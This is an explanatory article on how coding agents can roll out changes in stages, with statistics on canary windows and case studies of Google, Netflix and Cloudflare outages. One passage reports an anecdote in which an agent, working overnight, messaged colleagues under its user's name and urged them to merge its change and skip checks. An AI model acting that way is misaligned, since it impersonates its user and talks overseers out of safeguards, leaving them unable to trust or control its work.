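# Teaching autonomous coding agents to roll out changes in stages

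## Staged rollouts and the agents that run them

A staged rollout releases a software change to a small part of a system first, and to the rest only after a check. Engineers used staged rollouts long before there were coding agents, which are language models that write code and run commands over many steps with little supervision. Suppose an agent has to change a timeout setting (how long a server waits for a reply before giving up) on 40 servers. It can change all 40 with one command, or it can change one server, check how that server behaves, and then change the other 39. If the new value is sound, both methods give the same result, and the single command is faster. But if the new value makes one request in five fail, the single command causes that failure rate across the whole service, while changing one server first limits it to about one request in 200, assuming the servers share the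 traffic equally.

### The five steps

Production is the live system that users depend on. A rollout can divide it by machine, by data or by people. A host is a physical or virtual machine that runs the software. A shard is one slice of a data set, stored on its own servers. A user cohort is a group of users picked by some rule. *Canary Release* (2014), a short article on the method, lists several possible cohorts: a random sample, the company's own employees, users with a certain profile, and users in one region. Exposure is the share of hosts, data or users that the change has reached.

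The steps are these:

1. Choose the first target. This small part is the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. The part still running the old version is the control group.
2. Apply the change to the canary and to nothing else.
3. Wait. The time between applying a stage and deciding on the next one is the observation window. Real requests have to arrive before any trouble can show.
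4. Read the health metrics, which are measurements such as error rate or response time, for the canary and the control group side by side.
5. Proceed or halt. If the canary does as well as the control group, apply the change to a larger part and repeat from step 3. If it does worse, stop and return the changed part to its previous version, which is a rollback.

Engineers write the condition for stopping, called the halt rule, before the rollout starts. For the timeout change, the rule could be to stop if the changed server's error rate goes above twice that of the other 39 within ten minutes. With the number fixed in advance, nobody can look at a bad result and decide that it was acceptable.

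The control group matters because traffic changes by itself. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter by the company's reliability engineers, warns against comparing a system only with its own past, because a Monday release would compare weekend behavior with business-day behavior. How much traffic a canary needs, and for how long, depends on the service. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, describes one common pattern, in which new code goes out in successively larger waves. Each wave starts with "one box", a single server or container, and then updates its remaining servers in batches of at most 33%, so that about two-thirds of capacity stays healthy throughout.

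### Why tests before release are not enough

Even with good tests, Google advises against skipping the waiting in a staged rollout, because test environments are never identical to production and tests probably don't cover every situation. Some defects appear only under heavy load. Artificial traffic can exercise most of the code, but it is poor at reproducing the state that a live system builds up, such as the contents of its caches. On a billing system, it could even charge real customers' cards. In Google's experience, new program versions and configuration changes trigger the majority of incidents.

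Company figures support the same conclusion. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, about 18%, for failing checks. Stripe did not say how many of these rollbacks were false alarms. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey by the news outlet VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organizations test AI features before release, 61% had seen at least one feature pass testing and then fail customers within the past year.

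Staged rollouts also have limits, so they supplement testing but don't replace it. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent Claude Code to three changes, at least one of which had passed several weeks of internal tests. It promised gradual rollouts for such changes. But as paddo points out, showing a change to 5% of users for six hours won't reveal a problem that surfaces in complaints three weeks later. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a service that routes web traffic, failed for eight and a half hours in October 2025 even though it had staged rollouts. A valid customer setting had passed through two versions of the control system and triggered a dormant bug, and Microsoft had no test that covered both versions at once.

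### Blue/green deployment, feature flags and A/B tests

People often mention three other techniques alongside canaries. One is blue/green deployment, in which a team keeps two production environments as alike as possible and switches all incoming requests from one to the other (*Blue Green Deployment*, 2010). Switching back is quick, but every user gets the new version at the same time.

A feature flag is a setting inside the program that turns a feature on or off without a new release. AWS's *Implement change* notes that a team can turn a flag on gradually, as with a canary, or set it straight to 100%, so having a flag does not by itself make a rollout staged.

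An A/B test compares two versions to learn which works better, whereas a canary is meant to catch harm. The two use similar machinery, but according to *Canary Release*, an A/B test takes days and a canary takes minutes or hours.

### How a coding agent reaches production

A coding agent works in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command. A program around the model runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next action. The agent's trace is the full record of its actions and what it saw after each one. The tools and credentials that operators give an agent determine what it can do to production, and they can give it access by two quite different routes.

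One route runs through a release pipeline, the automated system that carries approved changes into production. After the agent submits a change to the shared code, the pipeline builds the program, runs the tests, installs the result on trial servers and finally installs it in production. In the setup AWS recommends, a failed test halts the pipeline or triggers a rollback. Engineers can also build the canary and the waiting into the pipeline, so that the rollout is staged regardless of the agent's habits.

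Getting a pipeline into that condition takes work. In *Prompt to Prod*, a talk about agents at the gaming company Roblox, Swerdlow described a project to let an agent set up an experiment on the company's homepage with no human help. The job had taken people 18 manual interventions and several weeks, including deliberate waiting while the experiment ran. Engineers connected the tools to the agent in a four-week sprint. They then found that these changes lacked automatic rollback, some skipped trial deployment, and test coverage was poor. They spent a lot of time fixing those gaps. At the time of the talk, only a small subset of Roblox's production changes went from prompt to production without a person looking at the code.

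The other route is for the agent to make changes directly, by typing commands into a shell on a server, working through a cloud console (a cloud provider's control panel), or sending statements to a database through a client. Such a command takes effect on everything it names. A script that runs through a list of 40 servers changes all 40, and a database update with no condition changes every row in the table. Here a rollout has stages only if the agent creates them or someone has put a control around the tool.

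There is little evidence on the direct route. The closest is a survey of 406 North American IT and platform leaders by Spacelift, an infrastructure software company. Help Net Security's *Most teams will ship AI-written infrastructure code with little review* (2026) summarizes the results. Most teams will apply AI-written infrastructure code, the files a tool uses to set up servers and networks, with minimal review or none. Nearly all the organizations reported at least one infrastructure incident caused by AI in the past year. The best-prepared organizations also let AI write a lot of this code, but they ran it through governed pipelines, and a meaningful share of them had no incident. Spacelift has a commercial interest in the conclusion that governed pipelines reduce incidents, and the survey doesn't report separately on agents that work in a live shell or database.

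The agent's own conduct still matters when a pipeline handles the rollout. Swerdlow recounted a story from a friend at an AI company who had left an agent working on a ticket overnight. The agent messaged the friend's colleagues under his name, asked them to merge its change, and told them it was fine to skip the checks. The anecdote is secondhand, but it shows how an agent using a pipeline might still get around a safeguard by persuading the people who can waive it.

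### How often agents start deployments

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of all deployments on its platform, up from less than 3% six months earlier. A later Vercel update put the share at more than 50% as of September. paddo notes that these figures include previews, which are temporary copies of a site for viewing a change, and that agents generate many of them. The figures are therefore weak evidence about what reaches real users, though they are good evidence about who starts a change.

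Anthropic's usage data shows a slower shift. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by purpose. The share mainly about operating software (deploying, configuring, running pipelines and monitoring) rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. The study left out non-interactive use, where nobody exchanges messages with the agent as it works. This omission matters here because such an agent has the most room to choose how it releases a change.

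An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. Deploying fixes to production web applications formed a recognizable group, and its average risk score of 3.6 out of 10 was among the higher ones. Across all actions, 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude assigned these labels, and the researchers couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. The low share of irreversible actions is limited reassurance about rollouts, because a bad timeout value is reversible but still hurts every user it reaches until someone reverses it.

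Companies are divided on how much of this to allow. Plumb reports that among respondents to the VentureBeat survey whose organizations use autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk changes into production with automated checks but no human review. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% a month before. The August survey had 140 self-selected respondents, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight. None of these sources gives the share of agent-initiated changes that go out in stages, which would be the most important figure here.

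### Two kinds of training

Developers have two main ways to change an agent's behavior by changing the model itself. One is supervised fine-tuning, which uses demonstrations, or traces of good conduct. The developer adjusts the model to make each action in a trace more probable, given everything that came before it. A demonstration for the timeout task would show an agent changing one server, waiting ten minutes, reading the error rates and only then continuing. Ordinary records of programming work probably contain few such examples, because a code repository records the change but not the ten minutes somebody spent watching a graph afterward.

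In reinforcement learning, the model tries the task itself, usually many times in a practice environment. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the right behavior, but the model learns whatever scores well, which may not be quite what the developer intended.

No published experiment seems to have trained a coding agent to stage its rollouts and then measured whether it does. Swerdlow mentioned that Roblox had tried fine-tuning open models to act like its best engineers, but hadn't got the results it wanted. He gave no details, so this is weak evidence on whether a narrower habit like staging rollouts can be taught. Roblox turned instead to written rules, drawn from old code reviews, that its agents consult as they work.

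This habit is hard to teach because waiting adds time and steps to a task that the agent is rewarded for finishing. Suppose a scoring rule gives 1 point once all 40 servers have the new timeout and takes off 0.01 for every step. The single command scores 0.99. A rollout in four stages, each with three steps (apply, wait, read), scores 0.88, so training will favor the single command. Without the step penalty, the two methods would tie, and training would still give the agent no reason to prefer staging. Staging scores higher only if some of the practice changes do damage and the scoring rule takes off enough points for it. Experiments are needed to measure how far agents actually cut corners under pressure to finish.

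The waits in real rollouts are also much longer than an agent usually works before stopping. According to paddo, Vercel moves through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, with six hours at each stage, and Amazon takes most of a week to deploy a change everywhere. Anthropic found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping in early 2026, and that only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted more than roughly 45 minutes. Swerdlow said that one in a thousand lasted more than 2.1 hours at Roblox, and that some agent tools shut off after four hours. An agent that staged a change on Vercel's schedule would therefore have to stop and resume several times, or leave the waiting to a pipeline. Users may also lose patience while they wait. In Anthropic's sample, 17% of human interruptions came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

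## Google's canary process: how much traffic, how long, which metrics

Google's reliability workbook gives the example of a small web service whose new version fails 20% of requests. If engineers release that version everywhere at once, 20% of the service's requests fail. If they send it only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises to 1% (20% of 5%). This limits the damage but makes the fault harder to notice, since a 1% error rate can look like ordinary noise on a graph of the whole service.

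Once the monitoring system records which version answered each request, the fault is clear, because the canary's error rate is 20% while the control group's stays near zero. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes a subtler case, in which a new version fails only for users whose name contains an apostrophe. Service-wide monitoring may not show such a fault until most servers run the new version, so Hilton, a Google engineer, suggests breaking down errors and response times by version. A coding agent that read only the service-wide error rate could easily miss a bad canary, even after a long wait.

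### Failed requests before a rollback

Four numbers give a rough estimate of the harm from a bad release:

failed requests = traffic rate × exposure × failure rate × time to detection

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a minute, a fault in the new release makes 20% of the requests it handles fail, and engineers need ten minutes to notice. If the release handles all traffic, 1,000 × 1 × 0.2 × 10 = 2,000 requests fail, compared with 100 if a canary limits it to 5% of traffic.

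Google relates such losses to an error budget, which is the number of failures a service can have in a period and still meet its reliability target. With a target of 99.9% over 30 days, this service could fail about 43,000 of its 43.2 million requests. The full release would use almost 5% of that budget in ten minutes, and the canary about 0.2%. The model is crude because it assumes that traffic is even and that engineers detect the fault as fast with a canary as without one. Google still recommends starting with the simplest model that meets a team's needs, because teams that pursue technical correctness tend to spend too much effort on modeling.

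Requests keep failing until the rollback is complete, so a realistic estimate adds the rollback time to the detection time. Hilton says that Google's teams roll back first and investigate afterward. Engineers make mistakes when they write a quick fix under pressure, and Google has often seen such fixes fail or make matters worse.

Rolling back has to be possible, though. If a new version needs a new database column, the old version may not work once the column is added. Hilton's solution is to release an intermediate version that can handle the new column but has no new features, then change the database, and finally release the version that uses the column. This lets the team go back one version at any point without changing the database.

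Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues are less confident about rollbacks in *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper on site reliability engineering. When AI tools produce many changes quickly, returning to the last good version may also remove dozens of later changes, including security fixes. They favor turning off the faulty code with a feature flag or having AI write a targeted fix. Their objection is strongest when a fault is found late. During a canary, there may be no later changes to lose, which is a good reason to catch the fault then.

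### How long to wait

The length of the observation window depends on how rare a fault the team wants to catch. Let q be the share of the new version's requests that fail, and assume for now that the old version never fails, so a single failure reveals the fault. The chance that n independent requests all succeed is (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, (1 − q)^n must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q), which is close to 3/q when q is small.

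The table applies this to two services that each send 5% of their traffic to the canary. One receives 1,000 requests a minute and the other 1,000 a day.

| Requests that fail | Canary requests needed | Wait at 50 a minute | Wait at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 17 seconds | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 minutes | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 hour | 60 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10 hours | 20 months |

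The right waiting time depends on the change, because rarer faults take longer to detect. Ten minutes on the busier service is ample for detecting a fault that affects one request in five, but nearly useless for one that affects one in 10,000. An agent that knows the canary's traffic can calculate the rarest fault its wait would reveal, and a training example can include that calculation.

A small canary reduces failed requests because real monitoring has delays that extra traffic doesn't shorten. In 3/q requests, about three fail, whatever the exposure. If a team could watch every request and halt instantly, a full release would therefore cause no more failures than a 5% canary, and it would expose the fault 20 times sooner. But if collecting and checking the data takes five minutes, a fault that hits 20% of requests causes 1,000 failures at full exposure and 50 with the canary. A fault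 that hits one request in 10,000 would cause half a failure on average in the same five minutes at full exposure. Waiting ten hours for the canary to find such a fault makes sense if each failure is serious, such as a double charge to a customer's card, but probably not for an error message that disappears when the user reloads the page.

Most old versions do produce some errors, and then one failure in the canary proves nothing. The team has to show that the canary's error rate is higher than the control group's. A standard approximation for the number of canary requests is

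n ≈ 10.8 × p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the difference between the two error rates and p is their average. This gives a 95% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, provided the control group is large enough for its own rate to be well established. If the old version fails 1% of requests and the new one 2%, the canary needs about 1,600 requests, or 32 minutes at 50 a minute. Without the background errors, a fault of the same size would have shown in six minutes. A rise from 1% to 1.1% needs about 112,000 requests, or a day and a half. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the wait.

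These figures are useful for checking halt rules. The rule suggested earlier for the timeout change was to stop if, within ten minutes, the changed server's error rate went above twice that of the other 39 servers. If those servers normally fail 1% of requests, the changed server would have to handle about 160 requests a minute during that time for the comparison to be fair.

How often a team releases limits how long each canary can run. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results and make the state of the system harder to follow. A team that releases 20 times a day can therefore give each canary at most 72 minutes. At 50 requests a minute, that is enough to find a fault that hits one request in 1,200. If AI tools quadrupled the number of releases, each canary would have 18 minutes, enough to find a fault that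 hits one request in 300. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect standard canaries and their waiting periods to become bottlenecks for this reason. They propose "Adaptive Progressive Rollouts", which use automated health checks that run at machine speed, but they give no results for them. Faster analysis would remove some of the delay, but each canary would still have to wait for enough requests to arrive.

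A team can shorten the wait by enlarging the canary in stages. Raising exposure from 5% to 50% cuts the wait for the rarest fault in the table from ten hours to one. Google suggests keeping the first stage small, while nobody knows how the release will behave, and checking only the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages have more traffic, which allows subtler measurements.

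The time of day when a canary runs matters as well as its duration. A canary that runs at three in the morning can collect as many requests as the formula requires and still miss a fault that appears only under the midday load, when many requests write to the same database record at once. This is a particular risk with agents that work overnight.

### Which metrics to read

Google recommends ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice and using the top few, perhaps no more than a dozen. For its example service, the best two are response codes, which show whether each request succeeded, and response time. CPU usage is a poorer choice because it can rise without harming users. If a noisy metric keeps stopping good releases, operators start to ignore the canary or turn it off.

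Even error codes need interpretation. A 404 means the server couldn't find what the user asked for, which could be caused by a faulty release or by a mistyped link that thousands of people follow from a discussion board. Google therefore leaves out the 400-level codes, which generally indicate a problem with the request, and has a separate program check that certain pages still exist.

Each added metric also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a good release has a 5% chance of failing each of 12 independent metrics, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one. A team can set looser limits to avoid this, but then more bad releases get through.

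Averages can hide harm too. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the start of a video. A new version could make more viewers wait a very long time without changing the average delay, and Netflix's engineers would treat that as a severe fault. The company therefore compares the whole spread of delays. It also counts successful starts, because a video that never starts has no delay to record.

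Google's rule is that a metric should be calculated over an interval no longer than the canary. In Google's example, a 30-minute canary is judged by errors per hour, so an unrelated problem before the canary started could make the new version look bad. An hourly average can also understate a new version's failures. Ten minutes after a server receives a version that fails 20% of requests, the average still consists mostly of the old version's results and shows only about 3%.

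### What to compare the canary with

A team without a control group can only compare the service with its own past, which Google warns against because traffic changes over time. An agent that changes all 40 servers with one command and then looks at a graph is making this comparison with every user exposed. A blue/green deployment that switches all traffic at once has the same weakness. A fault may show sooner at full exposure, but if rollback is slow, users may suffer a large burst of errors instead of a small number over a somewhat longer period.

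A control group corrects for changes over time only if it resembles the canary. In any large set of servers, some are overloaded or run on different hardware. If the canary is a single server, its results may reflect that server's peculiarities more than the effect of the change. Using more servers in the canary reduces this risk.

Recently started programs also behave differently from ones that have run for weeks, for instance because their caches are empty. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, part of the documentation for a release tool, therefore recommends using a fresh copy of the old version as the control, rather than the existing production servers. The copy should start at the same time as the canary, run on the same number of servers, and receive the same kind and amount of traffic. This requires some extra capacity, but it leaves the version as the main difference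 between the groups.

The canary and control groups usually share databases, networks and other services. If the new version sends so many queries that it slows a shared database, response times rise in both groups, and comparing them may show nothing wrong. Google's remedy is to check absolute limits as well, such as the service's reliability target. Shared parts can also make a good release look bad. A user's first request may go to the canary, whose answer changes what the user asks for next, and the second request may go to the control group. Google therefore warns that a failed canary is a reason to stop and investigate, but doesn't prove that the new version is at fault.

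### Canary Analysis Service

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the internal system Google used to automate these comparisons. The system evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes a day, including new program versions, configuration changes and new data sets.

A separate rollout tool applies the change to the canary, then sends the service a list of the processes in each group and the period to compare. The service fetches the measurements and runs a set of checks. Each check applies a statistical test to one metric, for example to determine whether the canary's crash rate is significantly higher. In practice, the service needs at least five minutes of data. It returns FAIL if any check fails and PASS otherwise, but it can also return NONE when the underlying systems are unavailable.

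Some changes need two comparisons because a fault in the front end, the part of a program that users see, may cause trouble in the back-end servers. The service can compare the new front end with the old one, and also compare the back-end servers that each uses.

The designers deliberately left out confidence scores because each rollout tool would then have to decide how much confidence was enough. Given a PASS or FAIL, a tool only has to proceed, roll back or call a person. The service never changes production itself, so the tool that carries out the rollout doesn't judge the result. This separation would also suit a coding agent that has a reason to finish quickly.

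The service also learns from past releases. If a metric regularly jumps during healthy rollouts, the service stops counting the jump as a failure. This reduces false alarms, but if someone keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually treats the dangerous behavior as normal. Davidovič and Beyer expected this risk to shrink as people came to trust the verdicts and investigated failures instead of retrying. An agent that retries after every failure could bring the risk back, and much faster than a person could.

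In some incidents, users ignored a failed canary and pushed out a broken release. In response, the developers added plain-language explanations of the service's verdicts.

Another weakness comes from comparing the groups only with each other. When a metric is normally at or near zero, a trivial change can look enormous in relative terms. If errors rise from one to two per million requests, the rate has doubled, but the service owner may not care.

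Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to require a formal review. They also report that groups at Google that don't use it have such outages at a noticeably higher rate. This suggests that the service helps, but careful groups may have been more likely to adopt it. The team considered measuring the difference directly by ignoring a sample of failed verdicts, but decided that too many other factors affect the size of an outage for this to give a clear answer. Instead, it reviewed large past outages to find ones the service could have prevented with additional features.

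### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if someone runs it once. Repeating the test as data accumulates raises the chance of at least one false alarm. With twenty independent tests, that chance would be 64%. It rises more slowly when someone repeatedly checks accumulating data, because each check includes the earlier data.

Netflix's older canary system used tests meant to be run only once, but Lindon and colleagues found that developers ran them repeatedly, hoping to catch faults early. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated 100 canaries in which both versions were identical. They added one measurement to each group at a time, up to 5,000, and tested after every addition. Two common tests raised false alarms in more than half of the simulations, Kolmogorov–Smirnov in 64 and Mann–Whitney in 57, while the researchers'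 own test raised none.

Theirs is a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks from the start. For each group it estimates the share of measurements at or below every possible value, and it puts a margin of error around that estimate. In an ordinary test the margin is

√( ln(2/α) / 2n )

where n is the number of measurements and α is the accepted chance of error. The sequential test uses a wider margin:

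0.85 × √( (ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n )

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. With the wider margin, the chance that the true values ever fall outside it is at most α, even if someone checks after every measurement for as long as the canary runs. The canary fails when the margins of the two groups no longer overlap at some value. At α = 0.05 and 1,000 measurements, the ordinary margin is about 4.3 percentage points and the sequential one 8.7. To get its margin down to 4.3, the sequential test needs about 4,100 measurements.

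The test's advantage is that it can stop as soon as a large fault appears. In one real canary at Netflix, it detected longer start delays after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The researchers chose these two cases to demonstrate the method, and Netflix has a great deal of traffic. They say the test takes longer to reach a result when data arrives slowly, as with successful starts on a rarely used device.

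The test also has a rule for passing a canary. The developer decides in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and the canary passes once the data rules out anything larger. An agent needs a rule like this at least as much as a halt rule. If it reads the metrics every minute and proceeds the first time they look healthy, chance also affects when it stops checking, and the likely error here is approving a bad release.

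Other sequential methods suit other kinds of data. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compares tests for data that arrives in batches, such as once a day, with tests for data available in real time. In *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes*, Lindon and Kallus developed a method for events such as crashes and calls to customer support. The streaming example in *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) instead makes the canary test faster by adjusting for known differences between devices, which removes some of the noise.

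An agent without any of these tools can use a cruder correction. If it plans ten readings, a 0.5% false-alarm limit on each keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. It has to choose the number of readings before the rollout starts.

### What a canary misses

Everything so far assumes that a change can reach one part of a system before the rest, which some changes don't allow, and that requests to the canary run the new code. The second assumption failed before Google's outage of June 12, 2025. According to the company's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, Google had added a feature two weeks earlier to Service Control, which checks quotas. The release went out region by region without trouble because the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change. When someone made such a change on June 12, the program crashed, and customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace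 saw errors. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google's view that a feature flag would have exposed the problem in staging. In the formula for the observation window, n should therefore count only requests that run the changed code, a count that was zero for the new quota check.

Slow memory leaks are hard to catch for a different reason. Suppose a new version leaks 100 megabytes an hour on a server with 8 gigabytes to spare. The server runs out of memory after about 80 hours. In a ten-minute window it loses only 17 megabytes, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation, and no request has failed yet. More traffic might speed up the leak, but a larger canary with the same load on each server would not. Jobs such as video encoding also need long windows, and Google's minimum for them is the time it takes to process one complete piece of work.

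Google's *Testing for Reliability* calls a fault first-order if a request runs into broken code, and second-order if one request damages data that a later request reads. First-order failures rise in proportion to traffic on the new version, while second-order failures rise with the square of that traffic. On this model, a 5% canary produces only one four-hundredth of the second-order failures that a full release would. If traffic on the new version grows exponentially at a steady rate, engineers can estimate a fault's order by multiplying the current rate of failure reports by the time that traffic takes to grow by a factor of e, then dividing by the total number of reports so far. For example, if that time is ten minutes and six reports are arriving each minute, a total of 60 reports suggests a first-order fault and a total of 30 suggests a second-order one. Most faults are first-order,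 but Google considers it important to catch the others during the release because the work they cause can increase very quickly.

Running a canary longer doesn't help if the few users who would trigger a fault aren't in it. Suppose a service has 20,000 users, two of whom have an unusual account setting that the new version can't handle. If the canary is a fixed 5% of users, there is about a 90% chance that it includes neither of them. The users in the canary could then send millions of successful requests without revealing the fault. To find it, the team has to widen the canary or include the unusual accounts on purpose.

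Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* (2025) argues that when a staged rollout misses a fault, the gradual release tends to make diagnosis take longer. Engineers usually look for a sudden change on their graphs and ask what happened at that moment, but a release spread over many small steps may not produce a sudden change. Fewer, larger stages would make the cause easier to spot but would expose more users at each stage. An exact record of when each stage began would also help, and a coding agent can easily keep one.

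On a service with little traffic, even common faults take a long time to show. With 50 canary requests a day, a fault that hits one request in 100 takes six days to find. Raising the canary's share to half of the traffic cuts this to about 14 hours but exposes half of the users to the new version. Another option is to copy real requests to the new version and throw away its answers. This provides realistic traffic without affecting what users see, but there are still only as many requests to copy as users send. It can also mislead if the two versions share a cache, because each request arrives twice and the second copy gets an unusually fast answer. Davidovič and Beyer advise against giving up on canaries where a sophisticated one isn't practical. A simple canary can still reveal a version that fails every request, because the fault appears on the first request it receives.

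## Cloudflare's 2025 outages: changes that reached every server at once

In 2025, Cloudflare released new software to one part of its system before the rest, but it usually sent changes to settings everywhere at once. Cloudflare runs a network of servers that pass requests between websites and their visitors and block attacks. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) quotes the company's estimate that roughly 20% of websites use it. Cloudflare had two large outages that year, on November 18 and December 5. It attributed neither to an AI agent, but an agent could easily make the same mistakes.

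Cloudflare already had a careful process for releasing software. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, describes a system that reads health metrics, such as the share of requests that failed over the past ten minutes, and automatically continues, pauses or rolls back a release. Engineers also run it on data from past incidents to see how quickly it would have reacted. According to *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's reform plan after the outages, new versions went first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. Settings went through a separate system, Quicksilver, which delivers a change to 90% of servers within seconds.

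### November 18: a database change and an oversized file

Cloudflare uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file listing the traits, or features, it uses for scoring. According to the post-mortem published on the day of the outage (Cloudflare, 2025), a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare then sent the new file to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

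At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables as well as the main ones. The query that built the file did not specify which set of tables to use, so it began to return duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 features, but the duplicates took it past 200, the most that the proxy had reserved memory for. The proxy handles every request to a customer's site. Its newer version could not handle the oversized file and crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots also blocked real visitors.

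Errors began at about 11:20 and lasted three hours and ten minutes for most traffic, until 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's reform plan gives the length as two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't match the times in the post-mortem. The company didn't publish the percentage of traffic affected, but it called this its worst outage since 2019 and said that most of its core traffic had stopped flowing.

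### Why the errors came and went

The engineers were making the permission change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time, which made the fault harder to diagnose. The query produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part of the cluster and a good one otherwise, so every five minutes either a good or a bad file could go out to the whole network.

If the update had reached a quarter of the cluster, about one file in four would have been bad, and every proxy would have received each bad file. A canary covering a quarter of the proxies would have caused roughly as many failed requests over time, but the other three-quarters would have served as a control group. At Cloudflare, all the proxies had the same file at any given moment, so there was no control group.

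The network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault, so engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time, and there had recently been a series of very large attacks on the internet. Both contributed to the wrong diagnosis, though Cloudflare says the alternating files first suggested an attack.

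An automated test found the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customer traffic in Cloudflare's timeline. But engineers weren't confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37, and they didn't stop the system from producing new files until 14:24. A record of which database server had built each file would probably have shortened the search, because the errors would have lined up with the updated servers. This is another case for attributable metrics, but here the label had to follow the data from one system into another.

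Sending each new file to a few proxies first would have helped more. Those proxies would have crashed, but the rest would have kept using the previous file, with bot scores a few minutes out of date. An agent making the permission change could have concluded that it was following good practice, because it was updating the database in stages and the database was returning accurate answers. To stage such a change properly, the agent would have to find out which programs use the database's output and monitor those too.

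### December 5: the main change and the side change

The second outage began with work on a security flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds the contents of a request in memory to examine them, and its limit had been 128 kilobytes. According to Cloudflare's second post-mortem (2025), engineers were using the gradual deployment system to raise that limit to one megabyte and protect as many customers as possible.

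During the rollout, the engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules didn't support the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customer traffic, so they turned it off. They made this second change through the global configuration system, which doesn't roll changes out in stages.

Cloudflare's engineers used a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a misbehaving firewall rule. They followed the standard procedure, and Cloudflare had used the killswitch several times before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. Because of a bug that had been in the code for years, the proxy correctly skipped the rule but then looked for the results the rule would have produced, found nothing and returned an error.

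The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and engineers had restored all traffic by 09:12. For about 25 minutes, nearly every request failed for customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

A short canary would very probably have caught this. If 28% of requests fail, ten requests are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A canary on 1% of the network, stopped after ten minutes, would have caused about 1/250 as many failed requests as the actual outage did.

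This estimate assumes that the canary resembled the whole network. The fault affected only customers who were on the older proxy and used the Cloudflare Managed Ruleset, a set of firewall rules for paying customers. Cloudflare usually releases changes to employees and free customers first, so the fault might not have appeared in those early stages. It would then have appeared when the change first reached paying customers, still well before it reached everyone.

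### Whether to stage an urgent fix

React (2025) disclosed the flaw on December 3 with the maximum severity score of 10.0 and told users to upgrade immediately. An attacker could run code on a vulnerable server with a single request, without logging in. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* (2025) reports attempts to exploit it within hours. By December 11, Cloudflare's firewall had counted 582 million requests that matched its rules for the flaw, though some came from security companies' scanners, so the count overstates the number of attacks. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response center, JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several attackers exploited the flaw within a short period and a website was defaced.

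The argument for skipping stages is that delay leaves customers exposed to attacks, and the damage from a break-in can last much longer than an outage. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) compares this kind of change to surgery, which is risky but which people choose because they think doing nothing is riskier. If attackers are already breaking into customers' servers and no other protection exists, a fix that reaches everyone in seconds may well be worth the risk of an outage.

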